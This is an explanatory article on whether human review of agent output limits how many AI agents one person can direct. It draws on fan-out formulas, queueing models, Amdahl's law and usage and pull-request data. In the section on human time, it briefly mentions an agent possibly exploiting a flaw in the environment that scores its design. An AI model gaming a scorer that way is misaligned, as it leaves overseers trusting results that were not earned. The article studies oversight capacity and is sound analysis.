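# Human review as the limit on how many AI agents one researcher can direct

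## What review of agent output involves, and the claim that it sets the limit

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal, with little or no human intervention. Programmers and researchers now hand agents much of the work they used to do at the keyboard. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, states that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human workday.

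Someone still has to review what the agents produce, which means reading it, testing it, deciding whether to accept it and working out how it fits with the rest. Many engineers, researchers and economists now claim that review, rather than production, limits how many agents one person can usefully direct. They mean different things by this, and evidence for one meaning often has no bearing on the others.

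### One piece of work, from instruction to merge

Suppose a researcher who trains small language models wants to know whether they end up more accurate if training makes smaller adjustments in the first few hundred steps. She tells an agent which script to change, what to hold fixed, how many training jobs to compare and what to report.

The agent then begins a run, one stretch of unattended work from an instruction to an output ready for checking. It edits the training script and starts the test suite, a set of automatic checks that run the code to see whether it behaves as expected. Two checks fail, so the agent repairs the script and tries again. It launches six training jobs, three with the old start and three with the gentle one, and collects the results in a table. It then opens a pull request (PR), a set of code changes submitted for checking before they join the shared code, and reports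 in an attached note that the gentle start lowered the error by 1%.

The researcher now has two things to review, a piece of code and a finding. She reads the changed lines to see whether they do what she asked and nothing else. She looks at what the test suite covers, because passing tests cover only behaviour that somebody thought to check, and she reruns one of the training jobs. She then checks whether all six jobs used the same data and the same number of steps, and whether the 1% difference is larger than the scatter among the three repeats. Another agent has meanwhile changed the same script, so she also has to decide which version of one function to keep. She then merges the PR, adding the change to the shared code on which others build. Once merged, it is treated as accepted work, even if the 1% difference was an accident.

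The minutes below are illustrative.

| Step | Machine's minutes | Person's minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the instruction | 0 | 15 |
| The run | 200 | 0 |
| Reading the changed code | 0 | 20 |
| Testing it again | 30 | 10 |
| Checking the comparison | 0 | 20 |
| Settling the conflict and merging | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 230 | 75 |

Of the person's 75 minutes, 60 are review. The gap between agent time and human time can be larger in real runs. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before delivering a first draft of a research paper, while the human only set an access key and opened a terminal. An AI system reviewed the drafts, so those few human minutes do not include the time a scientist would need to decide whether to believe the papers.

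A person may also need to spend time on a task before the agent finishes. In OpenAI's records for the six months to July 2026, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a human four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026), about agents that design the protocols by which networked computers reach agreement, describes a need for human judgment at every stage. A person has to set the performance goals and safety requirements beforehand. Checking a long run early can avoid a restart later, though a fixed time budget reduces the need for such checks. Afterwards, someone must examine both the winning design and the environment that scored it, in case the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring.

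Some work avoids most of this review. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch project, according to the explainer *karpathy/autoresearch*, an agent edits a training script, trains a small model for exactly five minutes and computes one measure of error. It keeps the edit if the error falls and reverts it if not, so no person has to approve each experiment, and the agent can run about twelve an hour, or about a hundred overnight. Much of science has no such measure. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) starts from problems of this kind, where expert review remains essential and AI systems can generate candidate solutions faster than experts can review them.

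### How one step sets the output of the whole

Suppose a process has only two steps. Agents produce twelve changes a day, and one person can review five. The process completes five changes a day, and the backlog grows by seven. If the number of agents doubles, they produce twenty-four changes a day, but the process still completes five and the backlog grows by nineteen. If instead the person finds a way to review eight a day, the process completes eight.

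Output is the smaller of production and review throughput. Review throughput is the amount of agent output that a person can review to a stated standard in a given time. In this example, review is the binding limit, the step whose capacity sets the output of the whole process, so easing any other step adds nothing. If the agents had produced only three changes a day, production would have been the binding limit and another agent would have been worth having. Review throughput depends heavily on the standard, since a reviewer who is content to skim can get through all twenty-four.

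The management writer Eliyahu Goldratt built his theory of constraints on this arithmetic. *Theory of constraints, AI, and code review* uses the theory to advise teams to fit everything else to their slowest step, here by generating less code and reviewing more of what already exists. Easing a limit also tends to move it elsewhere. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, gives the example of the British textile industry, where faster weaving made yarn scarce and faster spinning then strained the supply of fibre.

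Before agents, review rarely limited how much software a team could produce, because writing code took longer than reading it. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) calls this a "happy accident of relative speed", since a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it and nobody had to plan for review to keep up. *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) cites research at Google that developers at large organisations spent 10 to 15% of their working hours reading and commenting on each other's code. PRs did wait, often for more than a day, but as Ronacher points out, they were waiting for someone to pick them up. Reading them still took less effort than writing them, and teams did not conclude that they should write more slowly.

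In a team where everyone both writes and reviews, each new writer is also a new reviewer, so the capacity to review grows with the capacity to write, but an extra agent adds no human reviewer. A human author had also normally understood a change before anyone else saw it. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) makes this point about scientific publishing, which assumes that the author has checked the work before referees check it again. When one researcher can produce more than they can check, the author's check is missing.

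### Three claims under one name

"Review is the bottleneck" can mean that review takes most of the director's time (the time claim). Records of how people who direct agents spend their days would settle this if they separated reading, testing and merging from choosing problems, writing instructions and waiting, but such records are scarce. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A quarter of the time saved may still be a small part of a working week. Experiments often leave out review time. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026), a study of how easy agents' work is to review, measured what the runs cost but estimated review effort from rubric scores, and language models wrote all 192 of its reviews.

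The ceiling claim is that beyond some number of agents, adding another adds no accepted work. This is stronger than the time claim and does not follow from it, because a person might review all day and still lack the computing power for the next experiment, in which case faster review would not help. The evidence to look for is accepted work per person at different numbers of agents, with the standard of review unchanged. Backlogs are a weaker sign. Ronacher reported more than 2,500 open PRs at the open-source project OpenClaw in February 2026, which shows that PRs were arriving faster than they were being reviewed, but strangers can send PRs to an open-source project, and nobody directs them the way a researcher directs her own agents.

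Anthropic's figures bear more directly on the ceiling claim and count against its simplest form. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so any ceiling lies well above what engineers accepted before agents. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain. But suppose its engineers had spent 10 to 15% of their hours on review, the share Monperrus reports for large organisations. Reading eight times as much code at the old pace would then take 80 to 120% of the working day. On that assumption, people must have read faster, software must have taken over part of the checking, or each line must have received less human attention.

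That last possibility leads to the correctness claim, which is that beyond some number, more agents increase the amount of accepted work but not the amount of correct work. This claim can be false even if the error rate rises. Say a person accepts 100 changes a month, of which 10 are wrong, then adds agents and accepts 200, of which 60 are wrong. The error rate has tripled, but the number of correct changes has risen from 90 to 140. There would be no gain in correct changes only if at least 110 of the 200 were wrong, though even 60 wrong changes might do more harm than the extra correct ones are worth if others build on them. Testing the claim requires following accepted changes and findings for months and comparing reviewers who direct few agents with reviewers who direct many.

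The evidence so far compares agents with people instead. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), a study of five coding agents, found that their PRs in popular open-source projects needed no more follow-up work per line than human PRs and contained warning signs of security flaws no more often. This is evidence against a general collapse in the quality of accepted code. It is weaker evidence about overload, because the comparison is not based on each reviewer's workload, and more lines at the same rate still need more repairs in total. The paper nonetheless concludes that review capacity is becoming the bottleneck.

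The ceiling claim and the correctness claim describe two responses to the same overload. An overloaded reviewer can either keep to the standard, which limits how much gets merged and makes the queue grow, or lower the standard and keep merging, which lets errors through. The number of merged PRs therefore does not show by itself that review is keeping up.

### Who makes the claim, and in what words

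The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote in *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle* that the natural bottleneck was "how fast I can review the results", and that he could review and merge only one significant change at a time. He had nonetheless begun to run several agents at once on jobs that need little review: questions about how existing code works, trial versions he meant to throw away, and small repairs. The limit applied to important work that he intended to keep. Superset, a company with a product to sell in this area, wrote in its blog post *managing coding agents in parallel* that its team wanted to go from seven agents per person to 100 by the end of 2026. It attributed the gap to the human, who must review each agent's code and also give feedback and choose its next task, so review is only part of the limit it described.

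Anthropic's report contains the best-known statement of this claim, in two slightly different forms. It first predicts that once AI-written code is as good as human code, people will stop writing code and only review it, and that if they cannot review as fast as Claude generates, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". Later it says that human code review already "has become a new bottleneck". The company explains this by Amdahl's law, which describes the effect of speeding up only one part of a process. If that part took a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s* of its original time. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives an example from research in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project, so making them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. Anthropic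 publishes no figures for review time or backlog alongside its statement, so the evidence is the company's own testimony, though it is well placed to know. The report also says that computing power or energy might turn out to be the constraint on AI progress. OpenAI does not single out review, but expects whichever tasks are hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, with computing power as a further limit.

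*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that "human verification bandwidth" is the binding constraint on growth across a whole economy. In its model, the cost to automate a task falls exponentially as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost to verify the result does not fall as fast, because checking takes human time and feedback is slow. Agents can therefore do a growing range of tasks that people cannot afford to check. The theory is consistent with the early spread of AI products for chat, images and short pieces of code, which users can judge in seconds. However, the paper is theoretical and does not measure anyone's actual review workload. It also predicts that firms under competitive pressure will find it profitable to deploy unverified work, so verification is not a simple ceiling on how much agent work gets used. For an individual directing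 agents, this is the correctness claim, that review limits how much of the agents' work can be relied on rather than how much they can produce.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that inside AI laboratories, the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code any more. The paper also argues that approval is meaningless if reviewers don't understand what they are approving.

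Gusev and Bernal Neira give the plainest account of research outside the laboratories. They gave groups of off-the-shelf agents a scope, access to the literature and an instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping. Within weeks the agents had produced notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but say they may lack the ability, as well as the time, to judge some of the rest. This is one team's experience and estimate. It is evidence of a backlog, but most of the material is still unread, so its value is not yet known.

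*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) analysed a sample of blog posts, articles and forum threads and found practitioners sharply divided over whether review becomes the bottleneck and whether people need to do it at all. Monperrus argues that agents can now serve every purpose of code review more cheaply than people can, so a person needs to step in only when an agent flags uncertainty or a change crosses a set threshold of risk. He accepts that the review queue becomes the binding limit wherever human review stays mandatory, and he proposes no longer requiring it for routine changes. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a team at the company StrongDM that no longer requires human review for any of its code.

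## Working out how many agents one person can keep up with

If review limits how much work a person can accept, we should be able to estimate how many agents that person can usefully run. Robotics researchers faced a similar problem about twenty years ago, when they wanted one operator to control several robots, and they called the number of robots an operator could handle fan-out. For AI agents, fan-out is the number that one person can keep busy without any of them waiting for attention. The basic estimate depends only on how long an agent can work alone and how much of a person's time each run takes.

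### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagined a simple robot that drives in whatever direction the operator sets and stops when it meets a tree or a rock. Its neglect time is how long the operator can ignore it before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the operator then needs to understand the robot's situation and give it a new direction. A robot that can go 40 seconds without attention and then needs 10 takes up 10 of every 50 seconds, or a fifth of the operator's time, so one operator can run five of them. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, reached the same result by counting how many other robots the operator can attend to while neglecting the first. Four 10-second interactions fit into 40 seconds,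 so the operator can run four robots in addition to the first.

For agents, let *U* be the unattended minutes in a run and *H* the human minutes that each run needs, including the instruction, any questions along the way and the review. Fan-out is then

*N* = 1 + *U*/*H*

Suppose each run lasts 60 minutes and needs 15 minutes of a researcher's time. While one agent runs, she can deal with four others, so *N* is 5. She gets through all five every 75 minutes, or 4 runs an hour. If the runs last only 30 minutes, *N* falls to 3, and she gets through all three every 45 minutes, which is still 4 runs an hour. The ceiling depends only on the 15 minutes she spends on each run, so adding agents beyond *N* doesn't raise it. With eight agents and 60-minute runs, each agent spends 45 minutes of every two hours waiting for her, and she still reviews 4 runs an hour.

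If she rejects a third of those runs, and a rejection takes as long as an acceptance, accepted work falls to about 2.7 runs an hour. Fan-out is still 5, so the loss doesn't show up in the number of busy agents.

The training experiment described earlier took 230 minutes of machine time and 75 minutes of human time, so *N* is about 4. In an eight-hour day the researcher can complete only six such runs, however many agents she has.

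Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound for identical, independent robots. For a mixed team, they check whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. An agent that needs an answer every 10 minutes fails this test if another agent needs a 15-minute review, because the first may sit idle until the review ends. The formula also assumes that a person attends to every run, so it does not apply to the very large fleets inside some AI laboratories.

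### When longer runs leave more to read

The example kept human time at 15 minutes however long the run lasted. That is reasonable if the output is a short answer, such as whether a change to the training script lowered the error. But an agent that writes code for twice as long will often leave twice as much code to read. Let *w* be the number of lines it leaves for review per minute of run, and *r* the number of lines a person can review per minute. A run of *U* minutes leaves *wU* lines, which take *wU*/*r* minutes to review, and the length of the run cancels out:

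*N* = 1 + *U*/(*wU*/*r*) = 1 + *r*/*w*

If an agent produces 10 lines a minute and a person reviews 30, one person can keep up with 4 agents (*N* = 4). Run length doesn't change this, because review time grows in proportion. A half-hour run produces 300 lines and takes 10 minutes to review, while a three-hour run produces 1,800 lines and takes an hour. Longer runs help only if each run also takes a fixed amount of the person's time. If each run also needs 5 minutes for the instruction, *N* is 3 for half-hour runs and about 3.8 for three-hour runs, and it stays below 4 however long the runs are.

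The speed *w* is an average over the whole run, including time when the agent writes nothing. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that agents write 140 to 200 lines a minute and careful readers read 20 to 40, which would put *N* between 1.1 and 1.3. But an agent that spends three hours training models and changes 60 lines averages only one line every three minutes. Reading its code would hardly limit how many agents a person could direct, though checking its results might. The formula therefore gives a much higher *N* for a researcher whose agents mostly wait for experiments than for a programmer whose agents write code all day.

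Longer unattended runs may also need more work beforehand. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes its instructions in formal logic. It might operate alone for a long time, but writing the instructions could take more of the operator's time than the robot's independence saves.

### Waiting, checking in and switching

The basic formula assumes that the person attends to each agent the moment it needs something. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time *W* that a drone spends waiting, which gives *N* = 1 + *U*/(*H* + *W*). In their experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated drones in two half-hour sessions. On average, a drone waited 82 seconds while the operator worked on its problem, 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator had not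 noticed that it needed help. Including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough.

When a finished agent run waits because the researcher is reviewing another, she loses machine time but still reviews 4 runs an hour. The waits that Cummings and Mitchell recorded as unnoticed also wasted the operator's time, because they counted a wait as unnoticed only when the operator was doing nothing else.

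Long and colleagues found the same problem among 14 developers who regularly ran several agents. Some of the developers would discover that an agent had been waiting a long time for an answer. The researchers built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention and had 16 developers try short coding tasks with and without it. With the dashboard, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and developers completed 63% more tasks per minute. They did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. The results suggest that the effort of keeping track was part of what had limited them to about two agents. But the sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, so they are weak evidence about how many agents someone could direct over a week of research.

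People also interrupt agents that could have kept working. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. Suppose an agent could work alone for an hour, but its operator distrusts it and checks it after every 20 minutes of work. If each check takes 15 minutes, *N* falls from 5 to 2.3.

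Each time a person returns to an agent, they also need time to remember what it was doing and why. Olsen and Goodrich thought this switching time was "probably the largest contributor" to the upper limit on fan-out, and expected it to grow with the number of robots. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure it separately from the rest of the interaction time. For AI agents, the evidence is mostly testimony. One developer told Long and colleagues that by the time they got back to the first window, they had forgotten what they had asked the agent to do.

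If switching between agents takes more time as agents are added, throughput can fall instead of levelling off. The table again uses the 60-minute runs, with the illustrative assumption that each additional agent adds one minute to the human time every run needs.

| Agents | Runs reviewed per hour, no switching cost | Runs reviewed per hour, with switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
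| 5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

When switching between agents is taken into account, twelve agents yield no more than three do. Some survey evidence supports a decline of this kind. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reported on a survey of 1,488 full-time American workers by Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside. According to The Decoder, the workers' perceived productivity peaked at three simultaneous AI tools and dropped beyond four. Those whose jobs required close oversight of agents also reported 12% more mental fatigue. But the productivity result concerns tools rather than agents, and people can misjudge their own productivity.

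### The shared queue of a team

If each agent waits for its owner to deal with a finished run before starting another, five agents can never leave more than five runs waiting. Uneven timing still reduces output. Suppose the lengths of runs and reviews both follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones. Sometimes several agents finish together and sometimes none has finished, so five agents yield about 3.2 reviewed runs an hour instead of 4. Eight agents yield about 3.9, because a finished run is nearly always ready. A few agents more than *N* can therefore be worth having if switching between them is easy.

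A team's shared queue works differently. PRs arrive from many people's agents, which move on to new work without waiting for review. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use queueing theory to model workflows of this kind. The main quantity is utilisation, the share of the reviewers' available time that the arriving work needs. In the simplest case, with one reviewer and an average review of 15 minutes, the mean time a PR spends in the system, including the review itself, is

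15/(1 − utilisation) minutes

This gives 30 minutes at 50% load, 75 minutes at 80% and 300 minutes at 95%, and at 100% the queue grows without end. The reviewer can handle at most 4 PRs an hour, so going from 80% to 95% load means going from 3.2 arrivals an hour to 3.8. Those extra 0.6 PRs an hour make the wait four times as long, because a reviewer at 95% load has only three spare minutes an hour to catch up after a busy spell.

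This formula depends on several assumptions. PRs arrive at random, independently of one another, and no fewer arrive when the queue is long. Review times follow an exponential distribution. The reviewer keeps a constant pace and never abandons a PR, and the load stays the same for long enough that the averages settle. The more general formula in Bartolucci and Vivo's model allows other distributions of review time. The average wait before review starts is then

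*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × the mean review time

where *ρ* is utilisation and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. In the exponential case *c* is 1. If every review took exactly 15 minutes, *c* would be 0 and the wait would halve, so a PR at 80% load would spend 45 minutes in the system instead of 75. A few very long reviews push *c* above 1 and lengthen the wait for everyone. So do bursts of arrivals, for example when agents that ran overnight all submit their work before the reviewer starts in the morning.

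Errors that a reviewer misses add to the load later, when they need repair. Suppose 3.2 PRs arrive an hour, each takes 15 minutes to review, and one in twenty later takes the same reviewer two hours to repair. Reviews alone fill 48 minutes of each hour, a load of 80% that seems safe. Repairs add another 19 minutes, which brings the total to 67 minutes of work per hour, so the queue grows without limit. Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that AI relieves an overloaded team only if review plus expected repairs takes less human time than doing the work by hand, and only if the team gives AI a large enough share of the tasks.

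Their model also predicts that as work piles up, a reviewer who wants to minimise total cost will let more drafts through unchecked and spend less time on the rest, because each minute spent on one draft delays everything behind it. This is a mathematical result about a rational reviewer, not an observation of real ones. If people behave this way, waiting times will understate the overload. Heavy load may also harm the work of reviewers who don't change their standards. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. The basic fan-out formula, however, assumes that the person is busy all the time.

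### The most that faster agents can save

Amdahl's law gives the same ceiling as the fan-out formula when it starts from the same task. Suppose that before using agents, the researcher spent 60 minutes writing a piece of code and 15 minutes checking and merging it, so writing took 80% of the time. If an agent did the writing instantly, the task would still take her 15 minutes, so she could work at most 5 times as fast. Fan-out was also 5 for 60-minute runs, since both numbers are 75 divided by 15. Five agents that each work at her old pace produce as much reviewed work as one infinitely fast agent. If she waits for a single agent that writes four times as fast as she did, the speedup is 1/(0.2 + 0.8/4), or 2.5.

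The law uses each task's share of working time before the agent was introduced, which is easy to confuse with its share afterwards. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, gives the example of a researcher who codes with an agent for four hours at four times the old speed and then spends four hours in meetings. The coding would once have taken sixteen hours, so she does twenty hours of old-style work in eight, an overall speedup of 2.5. A researcher who used to spend half of an eight-hour day coding, and has no more code to write than before, gets a speedup of only 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4), or 1.6. Even an infinitely fast agent could not raise it above 2. The largest part of her shortened day is whatever filled the other four hours, which may have nothing to do with review.

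### How many agents people run

Jellyfish's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* has the largest set of observations. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams' work, analysed 30 days of usage records from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and counted how many sessions each user had active at once. During that period, 84% of users never ran more than two agents at once, 11.4% peaked at three and 4.7% reached four or more. Only 6.1% of all active time involved more than one agent. Even the users who reached four or more spent over 80% of their active time with just one.

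Some of these users had barely tried the tool. Among those who never ran more than one agent, the median user was active for 0.7 hours in the month and committed no code, compared with 32.5 active hours for the median user who reached four or more. Someone who uses an agent for less than an hour a month has not reached any limit on review. The records also leave out other companies' tools and any helper agents that a session starts by itself.

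METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers far fewer people but links the number of agents to an estimate of the time saved. It uses 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR technical staff produced in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each day's successful work. METR divided this estimate by the time the person spent, counting every ten-minute window in which they typed at least one message.

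| Staff member | Average number of main agents | Estimated time-saving factor | Hours a day using Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.6 | 11.3 |
| B | 1.52 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| C | 1.40 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| D | 1.17 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| G | 1.05 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

People who ran more agents generally had higher savings, but METR does not claim that the extra agents caused the savings. Staff member A also used Claude Code for almost three times as many hours a day as anyone else. Before starting, he wrote detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, which let some agents run alone for one to three hours or more.

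METR treats the factors as a soft upper bound on the real gain because people give agents tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and because the language model usually estimated longer times than the staff did. The recorded time also leaves out review done without typing a message, such as half an hour spent reading an agent's code. The more of this silent review someone does, the more the factor overstates the saving.

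Developers who often work in parallel run somewhat more agents. Eight of the 14 developers Long and colleagues interviewed usually ran three sessions. The most they had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one who sent small, separate repairs to 20 sessions in the cloud. They mostly started another agent because they were waiting for the first. This fits the fan-out formula, in which people add agents until managing them fills the waiting time.

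It also suggests that numbers may be low simply because most runs are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that only one in a thousand stretches of uninterrupted work by Claude Code lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and that the median was much shorter. A 42-minute run with 15 minutes of human time would give an *N* of 3.8. But if an agent works for three minutes and its user then needs three minutes to read the result and reply, *N* is only 2, and the user may not have begun the review that decides whether to merge.

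Other explanations fit the same numbers. A project may have few tasks that agents can do at the same time without changing the same files. One developer told Long and colleagues that reconciling overlapping work took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have. Jellyfish mentions limited attention, but also infrastructure, budgets and lack of experience. WorkOS, a company that sells login and permission software, quotes Jellyfish's Arcolano as saying that many companies lack the infrastructure or permission systems to run autonomous agents at scale.

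Jellyfish's usage records do not establish a hard limit of four agents beyond which output stops growing, although a page from the software company Tessl describes the research that way. Users who peaked at four or more agents made more commits per hour than those who ran only one, and commit counts do not measure how much work was accepted.

Danjou (2026) writes in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You* that he runs seven Claude sessions in parallel, but that his practical output is limited to what he can review and merge before switching between them wears him out. This is direct testimony that review is the limit, though his company, Mergify, sells tools for merging code. Mergify's engineers were on course for 2.7 PRs each per working day in 2026, up from 1.3 in 2023. The worked example, at 4 runs an hour, would allow 32 runs in an eight-hour day. Either a PR takes far more than 15 minutes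 of human time, or it needs several runs, or engineers spend most of the day on other work. We can't tell which from the PR count.

A record of who waits for whom would distinguish between these explanations. If finished runs pile up while the person is busy reviewing others, review is the limit. If the person waits for agents to finish, longer runs or more agents would help, provided there are separate tasks to give them. If finished runs sit unnoticed while the person is free, a better dashboard may help more than faster review.

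## Measuring whether review is falling behind

Few teams record who waits for whom, but nearly every software team has a log of its PRs that shows who opened each one, who commented on it, who approved it and when it merged. These logs provide plenty of data. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), the code-hosting service GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million PRs a month in June 2026.

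A team that watches only its delays may still miss an overload, because reviewers can lower their standard instead of letting the queue grow.

### What to count, and how it misleads

| Quantity | Sign that review is falling behind | What else can cause it |
|---|---|---|
| PRs per person | Rises faster than review throughput | Splitting one change into several PRs |
| PRs per reviewer | Rises | PRs that are smaller or simpler than before |
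| Time from opening to first human review | Rises | Weekends, time zones, PRs that nobody owns |
| Time from first human review to merge | Rises | Larger changes, slow tests, authors who are slow to reply |
| Share of PRs with a substantive review | Falls | Simpler changes that need no comment |
| Share of PRs with no human review | Rises | Reviews that happen outside the PR |

A review is substantive if a person leaves at least one written comment. An approval without a comment is a silent approval. These labels only roughly indicate how carefully anyone read the code, since a reviewer may read closely and find nothing to say, or skim and comment on a spelling mistake.

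Delays are also hard to interpret, because they can have causes other than the reviewers' workload. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) cites earlier studies that linked the time a PR takes to its size, the author's track record, the reviewers' workload and the automatic tests. A delay also doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing, since a PR that stays open for two days may have had only five minutes of attention.

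Automatic accounts also distort the record. They made about 38% of the review entries and about half of all comments at a software company that He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. If an automatic comment is treated as the first review, the wait for a reviewer appears to be a few seconds, and the real wait is counted as time spent in review.

Human comments can also be a misleading measure of review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared PRs by agents and by people in the same GitHub projects. About 26% of the human review comments on agents' PRs were commands to an agent, compared with 1.6% on people's PRs. A reviewer who asks an agent to try again may have read the code closely or may have seen only that a test failed.

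The lack of a recorded review also doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the code. The software company Zed has built a tool, Delta, in which developers review and integrate changes inside their conversations with agents. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* points out that such reviews leave no trace in a PR, and that projects that turn PRs off disappear from new samples altogether. Even when there is a PR, if a researcher reads everything her agent wrote and then opens the PR under her own name, most studies will record no review unless a second person looks at it.

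### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied told engineers to double their merged PRs within twelve months. The company put no cap on its AI tools, which makes it an unusually favourable case. Its records cover 802 developers and 196,212 PRs from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 PRs a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The median PR also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller PRs.

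To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. The design is staggered because developers started at different times. The basic version is

log(PRs in a month) = *a* + *b* × (uses AI that month) + *c* × (after the mandate) + error

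where *a* is different for each developer, *b* captures the effect of using AI, and *c* captures any shift that affected everyone after June 2025. The estimate is sound only if the adopters' output would otherwise have followed the same path as their colleagues'. Output was flat before adoption, which supports this assumption. But if keen developers changed how they worked in the very month they took up AI, the method would credit AI with the result.

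The basic version gives an average effect of 42%. Adjusting for each calendar month separately lowers it to 22%, and two stricter methods give 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. When the effect can grow with use, the estimate rises from about 12% at first to 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. So AI probably raised output, but it is unclear how much of the doubling it explains.

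The company's review figures are simpler before-and-after trends, with no comparison group. Total PRs rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level and the number of reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The number of active developers also grew by about half, keeping pace with the number of reviewers, so the extra load came from each developer producing twice as many PRs.

The share of PRs with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive review fell from 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by an AI reviewer (an AI system that comments on or approves changes) rose from about 19% to 84%. The table combines the human shares with the growth in volume to show roughly what happened for every 100 PRs the company used to have.

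| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval only | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| All PRs | 100 | 310 |

The number of PRs with human comments rose, even though their share of all PRs almost halved. The number of reviewers also grew by half, so each did about as much substantive review as before. He et al. similarly found that the median reviewer left comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while approvals without comments roughly doubled.

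A person could do more than three reviews a month. At 15 minutes each, three would take only 45 minutes, so either these reviews take much longer than that or reviewers put other work first. The company's records show that substantive review did not grow with the load, but not that reviewers had run out of hours.

He and colleagues also compared PRs by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The PRs that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. They also waited about 15% longer for that first review and received about 9% more human comments, but needed no more rounds of revision. This could be because reviewers read code more slowly when nobody on the team wrote it. It could also be because developers give agents the more complicated tasks, since the comparison adjusts for a PR's size but not its difficulty.

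Across the company, the 90th-percentile completion time for merged PRs, counted from the first commit, peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For PRs with a substantive review, it rose from about 63 hours to 114 and was still about 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because more PRs skipped the queue for substantive review, some through automatic approval. Because the overall figure can improve while substantive reviews remain slow, delays are worth tracking separately for PRs that had a substantive review, a silent approval or no human review.

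### What a flat revert rate can show

At this company, the share of PRs that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. One might expect it to rise if reviewers were letting through much worse code. The share of PRs that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. They also found that in the one or two weeks after merging an AI-authored PR, authors were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project than to open a PR for a new feature.

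The revert figures are good evidence against a surge of obvious failures. If a third of the new PRs had broken the product within days, somebody would have noticed and reverted many of them. The merge rate is weaker evidence because it depends on how strict the reviewers are, and a team that approves everything has a merge rate of 100%.

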